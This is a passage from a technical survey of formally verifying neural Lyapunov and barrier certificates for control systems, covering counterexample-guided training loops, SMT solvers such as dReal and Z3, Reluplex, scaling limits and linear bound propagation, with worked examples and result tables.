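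They then joined the ellipse to the region covered by the network W with two more queries. In one, dReal proves that W decreases at some minimum rate wherever its value lies between c₁ and c₂. In the other, it proves that every state with W(x) ≤ c₁ lies inside the ellipse. If the set where W(x) ≤ c₂ also stays clear of the edge of the domain, every trajectory that starts in it enters the ellipse and then converges to the equilibrium. The largest region they certified this way covers about 96% of the oscillator's true region of attraction.

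*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* follows the same plan with a Taylor expansion. If K measures the size of the second derivatives of the controlled dynamics near the equilibrium, weighted by P, the quadratic function satisfies

rate of change ≤ −(λ − K‖x‖)·‖x‖²

where λ is the least eigenvalue of Q. It therefore decreases within the distance λ/K. The excluded ball has to fit inside an ellipsoid that itself fits within this distance, so its radius must be smaller than λ/K by a factor that depends on how elongated the ellipsoid is. For the matrix P of the Van der Pol example, the factor is 0.62.

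The weak point is K, which is the largest second derivative the paper computes at densely drawn samples. Like a Lipschitz constant estimated from samples, this value is not a proven bound, but interval arithmetic over the small ball could provide one.

### Exact reasoning up to the equilibrium

With polynomials, no ball around the origin has to be removed, because Z3 handles the constraint x ≠ 0 exactly. Abate and colleagues therefore obtain full asymptotic stability. They compared their method with that of Chang and colleagues on four polynomial systems, using only states without negative coordinates. Their networks, which have squared activations, gave certificates out to radii between 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues' method succeeded out to radius 1 with a ball of radius 0.1 removed, and timed out on anything larger. Polynomial systems favour a polynomial method, so the comparison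 does not show how the two would rank on a pendulum.

Exact reasoning can also prove stability where linearisation cannot. The system x′ = −x³ is stable, but its linearisation is x′ = 0, whose solutions do not converge. With V = x², the Lie derivative is −2x⁴, which is zero at x = 0 and negative everywhere else, so an exact solver proves stability immediately. Neither approach works for the cubic system of Liu and Fitzsimmons, which has no linear part and no polynomial Lyapunov function. For that system, a check with a tanh network and an excluded ball can establish at most practical stability.

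## The loop of training, checking and retraining on counterexamples

When a solver rejects a candidate, it also returns a state where the candidate fails. Adding this state to the training set, retraining and checking again forms a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). Abate and colleagues trace it to Solar-Lezama and others' 2006 work on automatic programming.

### The algorithm

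1. Draw a finite set S of states at random from the domain.
2. Train V, and the controller if it is not fixed, until no state in S violates a condition.
3. Fix the weights and have the solver search the whole domain for a state that violates a condition.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, stop. V is a valid certificate.
5. If the solver returns a state, add it to S and go back to step 2.

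Training adjusts the weights using a fixed set of states, and the solver then searches over states with those weights held fixed. This avoids solving the harder formula in which both the weights and the state are unknown.

### Three rounds by hand

Suppose the system is again x′ = −x, with V(x) = x² + c(1 − cos 20πx) on the interval from −1 to 1, and training adjusts only c, the weight of the cosine unit. For positive x, V decreases along trajectories exactly where 2x + 20πc sin 20πx is positive. The sine is zero at the twenty original samples, so the condition holds there for every c, and training can change c only when counterexamples are added.

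Training starts at c = 0.05, where there is nothing to correct. The solver then returns the counterexample x = 0.575, where the sine is −1. V decreases there only if 20πc is below 2 × 0.575 = 1.15, so c must be below 0.0183. A learner that makes the smallest sufficient change lowers c to 0.018. The solver then returns x = 0.075, which requires c to be below 0.0024, and the learner lowers c to 0.0023.

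| Round | c | Lie derivative at 0.575 | Lie derivative at 0.075 | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | +1.15 | +0.22 | Counterexample 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.018 | −0.011 | +0.074 | Counterexample 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.0023 | −0.58 | −0.0004 | No violation exists |

The third candidate passes narrowly. Up to x = 0.05 the sine is not negative, and beyond 0.0723, 2x is larger than the ripple. Between those points, the sum falls to 0.002 near x = 0.0715, and interval arithmetic needs boxes about 0.0005 wide to show that it stays positive. The Lie derivative there is only −0.00014, so dReal with a tolerance of δ = 0.01 could still return a spurious counterexample.

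### Why barely satisfied samples lead to long chains

The second candidate satisfied the condition at 0.575 by only 0.011, and V still rose in five other bands on each side of the origin. Less useful counterexamples would have led to many more rounds. With c = 0.05, V rises in ten bands on the positive side, centred at 0.075, 0.175 and so on up to 0.975. If the solver always returned the centre of the outermost band, and training lowered c just enough to remove that band, the loop would need ten counterexamples.

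Now suppose that training requires a Lie derivative of at most −x² at each sample, which is half of what the plain parabola achieves. With this margin, the same solver would return four counterexamples instead of ten, at 0.975, 0.475, 0.175 and 0.075. After the fourth, c is about 0.0012 and the check succeeds.

Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, describe the same problem in trained networks. Their basic loss penalises wrong values at the samples but does not reward larger margins. Training therefore often stops with values just on the right side of the threshold, and the solver easily finds a violation nearby. They address this by rewarding larger margins with a leaky ReLU, as Abate and colleagues do, up to a cap that prevents training from improving one condition at the expense of the others.

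Retraining on a new sample can also correct V over too small an area. According to Abate and colleagues, a learner given only one or two counterexamples per round may overfit them, and the solver then often returns a long series of states close to one another. They therefore add 20 random states near each counterexample.

In the ripple example, suppose training had stopped at c = 0.00238, just low enough to repair the violation at 0.075. V would still rise between about 0.068 and 0.075, and twenty random states within 0.01 of the counterexample would almost certainly include one from that range. Neighbours are less useful for finding distant violations. For example, states close to 0.575 would not have revealed the violation at 0.075.

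### Two counterexamples on a disc of radius 100

Abate and colleagues demonstrate the loop on the system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y inside a disc of radius 100. They fix both output weights of their two-neuron network at 1, so

V = (w₁x + w₂y)² + (w₃x + w₄y)²

and training has four weights to choose. The first candidate satisfied every random sample, but Z3 found a state where V did not decrease. The second candidate satisfied the samples and that state, and Z3 found another violation. The third candidate passed. A run with this network and radius took 3.7 seconds.

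A hand calculation shows what the loop has to find. V = x² + by² belongs to this family, and its Lie derivative is 2x²(y − 1) − 2by². Away from the origin, this is negative whenever y is at most 1. Above y = 1, the condition becomes

b > x²(y − 1)/y²

The right-hand side is largest at the edge of the disc near y = 2, where it is about 2,499. So b = 2,400 is slightly too small, and V fails only in two slivers near the states (100, 2) and (−100, 2), which together fill about 0.007% of the disc. Five hundred random samples would miss both slivers about 97% of the time, but Z3 decides the query exactly, so it must return a state from one of them. The required b grows roughly with the square of the radius, which is one reason larger domains are harder.

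### Four control tasks

Chang and colleagues use the loop to train a controller together with V. V's weights start at random values, but the controller starts from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller designed for the linearised system. Gradient descent makes only local changes, and they found it hard to learn a good controller from random parameters.

Their results cover four tasks. The original table gives no unit for the times, which are presumably in seconds. The last column gives the radius around the equilibrium within which the solver checked the conditions, except in the small excluded ball.

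| Task | State variables | Samples | Training time | Solver time | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 500 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 500 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 1,000 | 1,455 | 51 | Shown only in a plot |
| Balancing a two-link robot | 4 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 458 | 0.5 |

Training took most of the running time, and the solver never took more than about 7%. The solver's time did not depend only on the number of state variables, since the robot with four variables took nine times as long to check as the fan with six. Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of the LQR controllers.

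The faulty path-following controller and the relaxed conditions for the fan and the robot, both described earlier, qualify these results.

### A gradient search before the solver

Early candidates tend to have large violations, which can be found without a solver. Many versions of the loop therefore run a fast PGD search first and call the solver or verifier only when that search finds no violation.

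Li and colleagues search for a state x that maximises

min(∇V(x)·f(x), V(x) − c′, c − V(x))

This quantity is positive only if V rises at x and V(x) lies between c′ and c, the range where V should decrease. A store of fixed size keeps the states with the largest violations. After each search, the network trains on the stored states. Training ends when the store has contained no counterexamples for a set number of steps.

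In the rippled example, such a search could start from the samples where the loss was zero. At x = 0.6 with c = 0.05, the Lie derivative is −0.72, but its slope is about −121. Moving left by 0.007 raises the derivative to +0.09, which violates the condition. The ordinary loss is unaffected by this slope because it depends only on the derivative's value at each sample.

PGD search can still miss violations, because gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum below zero while a higher one exists elsewhere, so the final proof still requires the solver.

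Peruffo and colleagues use gradients after the solver runs rather than before. They scatter random states around each counterexample and move them in the direction that increases the violation. With almost no extra computation, this lets the learner train on larger violations than the one the solver returned.

### Starting without a working controller

The loop needs a reasonable starting point when it also has to find the controller. In an ablation, Li and colleagues skipped the first training stage and relied on counterexamples alone. This version scored 0% in all three tests on both the cartpole and the six-dimensional drone. The failures in the trajectory test mean that the controllers themselves did not work, regardless of the certificates.

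Li and colleagues explain that without a good starting point, training cannot easily eliminate the counterexamples, which accumulate until training fails. This is plausible because no V can satisfy the conditions for a controller that does not stabilise the system, so correcting V at one state only moves the violation to another.

Another arm of the experiment supports their explanation. It kept both stages but used random states in the first, instead of states chosen from inside and outside the estimated region of attraction, and it also scored 0% in every test. Two-stage training therefore works only if the first stage produces a nearly working controller.

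The successful experiments fit this pattern. Chang and colleagues started from LQR controllers, while Abate and colleagues analysed systems with fixed dynamics, so they had no controller to find. But the direct evidence comes from only two systems and one implementation, which used PGD search rather than a solver to find counterexamples.

### Why the loop may never stop

The loop can run forever even if a valid certificate exists. Suppose training on the rippled candidate always chooses a c just below the largest value the samples allow. After the counterexample 0.075, this limit is 0.002387. The solver could then return 0.069, which lowers the limit to 0.002362, and then 0.0735, which lowers it to 0.002350. Every c from 0 up to about 0.002332 gives a valid V. But if each counterexample is only a little closer to 0.0715 than the last, the limit approaches 0.002332 without reaching it, and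 every candidate is invalid.

A margin rules out such an endless sequence. Suppose that

- training makes the Lie derivative at most −γ at every sample outside a ball around the equilibrium,
- moving the weights by a distance d changes the Lie derivative by at most Kd at any state.

A rejected candidate has a Lie derivative of at least 0 at its counterexample. Every later candidate has a Lie derivative of at most −γ at the same state, so its weights must be at least γ/K away from the rejected candidate's. The weights of any two candidates are therefore at least γ/K apart, and a bounded set of weights can contain only finitely many of them.

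With ten weights between −1 and 1, and candidates spaced 0.1 apart in the maximum norm, that number can reach 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion. The argument also assumes that the solver settles every query and that training finds suitable weights whenever they exist. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find them, so a failure to satisfy the samples does not show that no network of that size could satisfy them.

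Abate and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the loop will terminate, and they limit their runs to 100 rounds and the solver to 30 seconds. If a run reaches either limit, it remains unknown whether the system is stable. The last candidate may be invalid, which would not mean the system is unstable, or it may be valid but too hard for the solver to prove in the time allowed.

SMT solvers do sometimes time out on valid certificates. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose certificates as formulas. They give most of the conditions to SMT solvers, with 30 seconds for each, and pass those that the solvers leave open to Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. Among the 81 systems that this method certified, 13 conditions had timed out and 8 had ended in "δ-sat", and Lean accepted a proof of every one.

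One of the conditions that timed out holds with a margin of 0.3 at every state it covers. It contains a cosine, which Z3 cannot handle, and it applies to an unbounded domain, which dReal cannot handle. Raising the time limit for each condition from 30 to 900 seconds increased the number of certificates the solvers verified from 58 to 59 out of 81. All 81 certificates turned out to be valid, so these figures do not measure how often a condition that times out is actually violated.

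### Barrier certificates and switched systems

For a barrier certificate B, Peruffo and colleagues require only that B does not increase on the boundary where B = 0. Random samples almost never lie exactly on this boundary, so the loss uses a belt of states where B is close to zero. Training can also reach a low loss without satisfying the condition, by reshaping B until no sample lies in the belt. Peruffo and colleagues observed this for every belt width they chose. They solved it by rewarding samples inside the belt where B decreases, instead of penalising those where it increases.

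With these changes, the loop certified all eight test systems in at most eight rounds, starting from 500 or 1,000 samples. For four of them, an earlier method that samples the state space uniformly and verifies only at the end had used between 65,000 and 2.1 million samples. The largest system had eight state variables, but it was easy for its size because its dynamics and certificate are both linear.

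The boundary condition can hold even when the system reaches an unsafe state, because it allows B's rate of change to be zero. For example, a system with x′ = 1 that starts at −1 reaches the unsafe state 1 after two units of time. With B = x³, a solver would still find no violation, because B is negative at the start, positive at the unsafe state, and its rate of change, 3x², is zero where B is zero. Requiring B to decrease strictly on the boundary fixes this, and so does requiring its gradient to be nonzero everywhere on the boundary. The linear certificates satisfy the second requirement.

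Some systems switch between several sets of dynamics, called modes. Huang, Li and Yin (2026), in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, train one network V_i for each mode i. Each network's output has to decrease while its mode is active. Wherever the system may switch from mode i to mode j, V_j has to be lower than V_i at that state, so the active network's output never jumps up at a switch. dReal checks all these conditions together and returns counterexamples for retraining.

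In one test, Huang and colleagues used a system with two linear modes. Each mode spirals into the origin on its own, but a suitable sequence of switches makes the system unstable. If the system could switch in both directions everywhere, no certificate could exist, because it consists of a pair of functions and each would have to be lower than the other. They therefore allowed each switch only inside its own small square, and the loop then found a valid pair. The check covers a disc of radius 6, except for a ball of radius 0.5 around the origin, so it proves practical stability.

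### Dynamics learned from data

The solver needs a formula for the dynamics, which an engineer can sometimes obtain from measurements. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* assumes dynamics of the form x′ = A·Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions and A is an unknown matrix. For the pendulum, the list could contain θ′, sin θ and u, and A would contain the coefficients that depend on the mass, length and friction. The list may also include functions that do not appear in the true dynamics.

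Each measurement records a state, a control input and the resulting x′. If the data are noise-free and varied enough, with at least as many measurements as functions in the list, linear algebra recovers A exactly. The loop then trains the controller and V on the recovered formula, and a certificate for this formula is also valid for the original system. If the data contain bounded errors, many matrices fit them, so the paper derives stricter conditions that V must satisfy for all of these matrices at once.

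Unlike the statistical bounds for trajectories, this guarantee covers every state in the checked region. But if the true dynamics contain a term that is missing from the list Z, the solver proves the inequality for the wrong system.

### Ready-made software and language models

Fossil 2.0, a tool by Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2024), automates the loop for a system the user supplies. Cao and colleagues ran it on the 49 systems in their benchmark that it supports, with a limit of 40 minutes per system. Fossil certified 8 systems under its own conditions, but only 5 of the certificates passed a check of the exact conditions, without tolerances or an excluded ball. Their own LLM2Cert certified 38 of the 49. Cao and colleagues designed both the benchmark and LLM2Cert around the exact conditions, which puts Fossil at a disadvantage.

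LLM2Cert keeps the loop but replaces gradient descent with a language model, which writes V or B as an explicit formula. The program first evaluates the conditions at sampled states and rejects the candidate if any state violates one. Candidates that pass go to the solvers and to Lean. Counterexamples and failed proof attempts go back to the language model, which can propose up to five candidates in total.

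The method certified 81 of the benchmark's 105 systems, compared with 63 when the language model made a single proposal without feedback. Most of the successes therefore came from the first formula, and the loop added 18. The model may have seen some of the answers during training, because 80 of the systems come from published papers. The method certified 66 of those 80, but only 8 of the 14 that Cao and colleagues constructed. The new systems also have more state variables, which could explain some or all of the difference.

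## Why SMT checking stops at small networks

In the control tasks of Chang and colleagues, the solver never took more than about 7% of the running time. With more state variables, it can take most of it. Abate and colleagues report that Z3 took 91% and 99.5% of the total time on two polynomial systems with three state variables. On harder queries, a solver may not finish at all. Solving time depends on the number of cases inside the network, the looseness of the interval bounds and the number of state variables.

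### Cases inside the network

At any state, a ReLU unit is either on and passes its input through unchanged, or off and outputs zero. If we know which units are on, the network is a linear function of the state, and a linear condition over a box is easy to check. Otherwise, a solver may have to try every combination of on and off units, up to 2^N for N units.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Let each input xᵢ lie between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and let V be the sum of

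- 1 − |2xᵢ − 1| for every input,
- max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂) for a requirement such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and a similar term for every other requirement.

The first kind of term is zero only if the input is 0 or 1, and the second is then zero only if the inputs meet the requirement. V is therefore never negative, and it is zero only at a solution of the puzzle. A solver that could always decide quickly whether V(x) ≤ 0 somewhere in the box would solve every such puzzle quickly. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units and each requirement takes one, so a puzzle with 50 inputs and 200 requirements fits into a single layer of 300 units.

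These puzzles need many inputs. When a network has few state variables, most on/off combinations of its units never occur. With two state variables, each unit of a single hidden layer switches along a straight line, and N lines cut the plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions, each with one on/off pattern. A hundred units have at most 5,051 patterns, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. The eight-unit network of Yarbrough and colleagues has 16 regions, compared with 256 on/off combinations. With six state variables, however, a hundred units can have about 1.3 billion patterns.

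Katz and colleagues tested several solvers on two networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. The solvers had to determine whether one output could reach a given value. There were eight such queries, with a limit of four hours each. The general SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none of them, and two other SMT solvers answered two each. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built for ReLU networks, answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

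Reluplex postpones the choice between on and off. It lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, tries to repair the inconsistency, and splits into two cases only after five repairs of the same unit. After splits on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined whether the rest were on or off. The worst case is still exponential, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes. Reluplex proved one harder property for 41 networks, which took about 1.5 million splits and four and a half days of computing in total, and it timed out on four more.

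Reluplex also accepts only linear conditions, so it cannot check the Lie derivative when the dynamics are nonlinear.

Smooth activation functions make the arithmetic harder, although they have no on/off cases. For polynomials, cylindrical algebraic decomposition eliminates one variable at a time, and each elimination can roughly square both the number of polynomials and their degree. Five variables require four eliminations, which can raise a degree of 3 to about 3¹⁶, or 43 million. This repeated squaring makes the running time doubly exponential, and NLSAT also has doubly exponential running time in the worst case. Tanh is defined using exponentials, and mathematicians do not know whether any algorithm can decide all formulas with exponentials exactly.

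### Loose bounds on the Lie derivative

dReal does not enumerate on/off patterns. Its running time depends mainly on how many boxes it has to split, and it has to split more boxes when its interval bounds are loose. Interval arithmetic treats every occurrence of a variable as if it could take its own value. For x between 0 and 1, it evaluates x − x as [−1, 1], although the answer is always zero. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem.

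The Lie derivative of a neural network suffers badly from it. For a single hidden layer of tanh units, the Lie derivative is

Σᵢ aᵢ · (1 − tanh²(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)) · (wᵢ·f(x))

where wᵢ contains the input weights of unit i, bᵢ is its additive constant and aᵢ is its output weight. Each state variable can appear in every unit and again in f(x). If the controller is also a network, f(x) contains all of its units as well. Yarbrough and colleagues give this as the reason why SMT methods scale badly: the solver has to handle the certificate, the controller and the nonlinear dynamics together.

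The bounds are loosest where large terms cancel. Take the system x′ = −x and the valid certificate V = 2x², but build V from 100 squaring units, 51 that add x² and 49 that subtract it. For positive x, V decreases along trajectories if its slope is positive, and the slope is 4x. On a box from a to b, interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately and gets a lower bound of

51 · 2a − 49 · 2b = 102a − 98b

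This is positive only if b is less than about 4% larger than a. Covering the interval from 0.1 to 1 therefore takes at least 58 boxes, while a single unit that computes 2x² needs only one box. A solver could merge these identical terms before it starts, but it cannot merge a hundred tanh units with slightly different weights.

Depth loosens the solver's bounds further, because the gradient of a deep network is a product of slope matrices, one for each layer. If the solver bounds each factor to within 10%, the product of two factors can be anywhere from 19% too low to 21% too high, and the product of four from 34% too low to 46% too high. The solver then adds many such products, some positive and some negative.

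On a large box, the bounds may be uninformative. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, and if the box is wide enough for every unit's slope to take nearly all of these values, the bounds on the sum include both positive and negative values. Wei and colleagues note that interval methods often give vacuous bounds on large domains in this kind of verification.

Splitting a box into narrower ones makes the bounds tighter, roughly in proportion to the width. If a larger network makes the bounds ten times looser, the boxes may have to be ten times narrower along every axis. With six state variables, that requires a million times as many boxes.

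### More state variables

With n state variables, halving every side of a box splits it into 2ⁿ boxes, as in certified training. For ten state variables, cutting every side to an eighth of its length produces about a billion boxes. Pruning can remove many of them early, but only where the bounds are tight enough.

The effect is visible even in small systems. When Abate and colleagues ran Chang and colleagues' method on four polynomial test systems, verification took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for the two systems with two state variables, and 13 and 24 seconds for the two systems with three. The systems also differ in other ways, so the extra variable may not explain the whole increase.

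*LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) provides a clearer test, using a software tool that trains Lyapunov networks on Zubov's equation and checks them with dReal. For a system with ten state variables, the paper compares checking the whole system with checking five coupled parts of two variables each. The candidate Lyapunov functions in this comparison were quadratic, so no neural network contributed to the difficulty.

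| Range of each variable | Whole system | Five parts |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.19 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| −4 to 4 | 4.3 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| −10 to 10 | No result after 12 hours | 2.1 seconds |

Splitting the system into ten one-variable parts also worked on the largest domain, in two steps that took about 5 and 23 seconds.

The jump from four seconds to more than twelve hours probably has another cause besides the size of the domain. On the two smaller domains, the certified region grew until it touched the edge of the domain, so the condition still held with a margin. On the largest domain, the divided checks stopped at about half the domain's width, close to where the condition fails. The margin there is close to zero, so a solver needs very small boxes to determine its sign.

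The division helps because each check involves only a few variables. One equation of the system is

x₁′ = −x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.1x₉²

Suppose every variable lies between −r and r. On the face where x₁ = −r, the right-hand side is at least r − 0.5r − 0.1r², which is positive for every r below 5, so no trajectory can leave the box through that face, whatever values the seven variables missing from the equation take. Liu and colleagues likewise find that the division into ten parts certifies the box from −5 to 5 in every variable.

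This method assumes the worst-case influence from the other parts, so it can reject a stable system. For example, the system x₁′ = −x₁ + 1.5x₂, x₂′ = −1.5x₁ − x₂ spirals into the origin. But at the corner of the box |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ r where both variables equal r, x₁′ is 0.5r, so a trajectory can leave the box there. Checking each variable separately therefore fails, even though checking them together succeeds with V = x₁² + x₂². The engineer has to divide the system so that strongly coupled variables stay together, and in some systems every such division leaves at least one large part.

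Liu and colleagues also trained neural networks for the ten-variable system. They could verify networks with a restricted structure, but the certified regions were smaller than those of the quadratic functions.

Other kinds of structure allow far more state variables. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, study discrete-time systems in which raising one state variable never lowers any variable at the next step. Some models of traffic networks have this property. They train a barrier certificate B that also never falls when a variable rises. The upper corner of a box of states therefore gives the highest value of B after one step, so a single evaluation there finds the exact maximum without interval arithmetic.

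Alavi and colleagues certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Their theory requires that if a state is unsafe, every state with equal or higher values in all variables is also unsafe. When a system has structure like this, the number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard it is to certify, but a general SMT solver does not look for such structure.

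### Seven units that are harder than 200

The number of units can be just as misleading. Abate and colleagues timed their loop on the system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y, using discs of six radii and eleven networks of squaring units. The times below are in seconds and include training. A dash means the run hit the limit of 100 rounds for the loop or 30 seconds for verification.

| Units per layer | Radius 10 | Radius 20 | Radius 50 | Radius 100 | Radius 200 | Radius 500 |
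|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 3.68 | 48.17 | – |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 2.27 | 1.90 | 23.10 | 70.65 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 1.96 | 3.03 | 53.17 | 72.09 |
| 50 | 1.63 | 2.99 | 7.02 | 11.46 | 30.89 | 12.01 |
| 100 | 1.87 | 11.85 | 21.65 | 51.63 | 165.99 | 33.91 |
| 200 | 11.41 | 63.03 | 110.25 | 119.40 | 301.71 | 371.65 |
| 5 + 2 | 0.56 | 8.86 | 121.30 | – | – | – |
| 5 + 5 | 1.62 | 1.34 | 21.78 | – | – | – |
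| 10 + 5 | 2.28 | 5.64 | 3.26 | 222.12 | – | – |
| 50 + 10 | 3.68 | 14.32 | 82.44 | – | – | – |
| 100 + 50 | 9.74 | 59.28 | 158.09 | – | – | – |

At radius 100, the SMT check took 119 seconds for a network with a single layer of 200 units, but it timed out for the network with layers of five and two units and for the one with layers of 100 and 50. The check finished for only one two-layer network at that radius, and for none at radius 200 or 500.

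Two hundred units in one layer are easy to check because they collapse into something much smaller. The networks have no additive constants, so a single layer of squaring units computes a sum of terms of the form v(ax + by)². However many terms there are, the sum multiplies out to

V = Ax² + Bxy + Cy²

The network with 200 units has 600 weights, but V has only three coefficients. Its Lie derivative along this system is

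−2Ax² − 2Bxy − 2Cy² + 2Ax²y + Bxy²

which has the same five terms for two units as for 200. The solver's task therefore hardly depends on the width of the layer, although training takes longer because it still adjusts every weight.

A second layer of squaring units raises the degree of V to four and the degree of its Lie derivative from three to five. The Lie derivative then has up to nine terms. The network with seven units in two layers therefore gives the solver a harder polynomial than the one with 200 units in a single layer.

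Valid certificates exist for all the networks that timed out. If V is a valid quadratic certificate, V² is valid too, because its Lie derivative is 2V times that of V, and a second squaring layer can compute V². The smallest single-layer network is also large enough in principle, because two squaring units can represent every quadratic form that is never negative. The extra units must therefore have helped with training at radius 500, although Abate and colleagues suggest that a small network may lack the flexibility for a large domain.

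The published times do not show whether a dash is due to training or to Z3. Abate and colleagues do give a breakdown for 50 units at radius 500, where Z3 took only 1.28 of the 12.01 seconds. The table shows that the whole loop performs poorly with a second layer, which is weaker evidence about the solver itself.

The 200 squaring units reduce to three coefficients only because their activation is squaring. Tanh units with different weights do not combine this way, so checking 200 squaring units successfully does not imply that a solver could check 200 tanh units.

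### The 100-neuron limit and later networks

In their 2022 survey, Dawson and colleagues wrote that no effective method for verifying certificates had yet scaled to networks with more than 100 neurons. They cited demonstrations with up to 30 neurons for SMT solvers and 16 for mixed-integer linear programming, which represents each ReLU unit with an on/off variable. They also wrote that the computation required by both methods typically grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

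Neuron count was already a rough measure then. Abate and colleagues had certified single layers of 200 squaring units two years earlier, and Reluplex had handled 300 ReLU units in 2017, though only for linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. Tools that verify a network's program code also check properties of its outputs, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts their upper limit at networks of 64 to 512 neurons.

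Progress in checking certificates themselves with SMT solvers has been modest. In 2024, LyZNet used dReal to certify networks with two hidden layers of 30 units each, for systems with two state variables. For one of these systems, a model of two connected power generators, the certified set covered 82% of the true region of attraction, compared with 19% for a sum-of-squares certificate of degree six. Checking the networks took between 200 and 2,000 seconds on a laptop, including repeated checks to find the largest level set that dReal could verify.

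dReal remains in use for small problems. Huang and colleagues chose it in 2026 for their switched systems because the conditions are neither linear nor polynomial. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) also relies on it, but simplifies a query first. The condition near the equilibrium limits the size of a matrix, and the paper measures this size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is easier for a solver than the spectral norm and never smaller, so the proof stays valid. It can be much larger, however: for the identity matrix in ten dimensions it is about 3.2 instead of 1, and such a loose bound shrinks the region that the solver can certify.

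Researchers have begun to replace SMT solvers for checking the networks themselves. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) extends LyZNet and still uses dReal for the quadratic function near the equilibrium, but checks the neural network with α,β-CROWN. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues describe verification as the main bottleneck for neural barrier certificates, because SMT solvers limit both the size of the network and the number of state variables. They replace the exact nonlinear conditions with linear upper and lower bounds, and report that this verifies larger networks than SMT solvers can.

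## Verifiers built for neural networks

An SMT solver such as dReal treats a network as one formula and bounds each operation separately. Verifiers built for neural networks instead work through the layers and enclose each unit's output between straight lines. The bound on the network's output is a linear function of the state, so the effects of one state variable on different units can cancel.

### Straight-line bounds on one ReLU unit

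Suppose we have to prove that

g(x) = x + 0.4 − max(0, 2x + 1)

is negative for every x between −1 and 1. The only nonlinear part is the ReLU unit, whose input y = 2x + 1 runs from −1 to 3. On that range, two lines enclose its output:

αy ≤ max(0, y) ≤ 0.75y + 0.75

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (−1, 0) and (3, 3). The lower line passes through the kink at zero and is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1.

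With y = 2x + 1, the upper line becomes 1.5x + 1.5, so g(x) is at least −0.5x − 1.1. The minimum of this expression on the interval is −1.6, which is also the true minimum of g. Interval arithmetic gives the looser bound −3.6, because it combines x = −1 in the first term with x = 1 inside the unit.

The proof needs an upper bound on g, which comes from the lower line:

g(x) ≤ (1 − 2α)x + 0.4 − α

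With α = 0, the bound reaches 1.4 at x = 1, which is too loose to complete the proof. With α = 0.5, the bound is −0.1 at every x, which completes it. The α in the name of the verifier α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes, which the verifier adjusts by gradient descent to make the final bound as tight as possible. A poor choice of slope loosens the bound, but the bound remains valid.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats this substitution layer by layer. For an upper bound on the next layer, it uses a unit's upper line if the unit's weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. For tanh and other smooth units, the lines are chords and tangents of the curve.

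Straight lines fit smooth units well on small boxes. If the input of a tanh unit varies over a range of width w, the chord stays within about 0.1w² of the curve. Halving the width of the box therefore divides the error by four, while the error of an interval bound only halves. To reduce the error by a factor of 100, the boxes have to be ten times narrower with straight lines and a hundred times narrower with interval bounds. With six state variables, straight lines therefore need a million times fewer boxes.

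### Branch and bound

Suppose the verifier had kept α = 0 and was left with the inconclusive bound of 1.4. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one again. One option is to split on the state of the unit:

- If the unit is on, x is at least −0.5 and g(x) = −x − 0.6, which is at most −0.1.
- If the unit is off, x is at most −0.5 and g(x) = x + 0.4, which is also at most −0.1.

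The other option is to split the interval. Between 0 and 1 the unit is always on, and g is at most −0.6. Between −1 and 0 the bound is still 0.4, but splitting again at −0.5 proves the condition on both remaining pieces. The proof then uses three intervals.

Splitting on whether each unit is on or off eventually decides any linear condition on a ReLU network, because the network is linear once every unit is fixed. In a deep network, requiring a unit to be on constrains an intermediate layer rather than placing a simple limit on the state. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for the multipliers used to include these constraints in the bound.

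Splitting the state space into boxes is usually better when there are few state variables and many units, and Li and colleagues do this for their Lyapunov functions. The boxes are independent, so a graphics processor can compute bounds for a large batch of them at once.

### Why products make continuous time harder

In discrete time, computing V at the next state puts the dynamics before the network like extra layers, and the verifier can propagate its linear bounds through them. In continuous time, the Lie derivative multiplies the gradient of V by f(x). Both factors vary with the state, and linear bounds fit such a product poorly.

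Let a be one component of the gradient and b the matching component of f, and suppose both range from −1 to 1 over some box. Since 1 − a and 1 + b are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives

ab ≤ 1 + b − a

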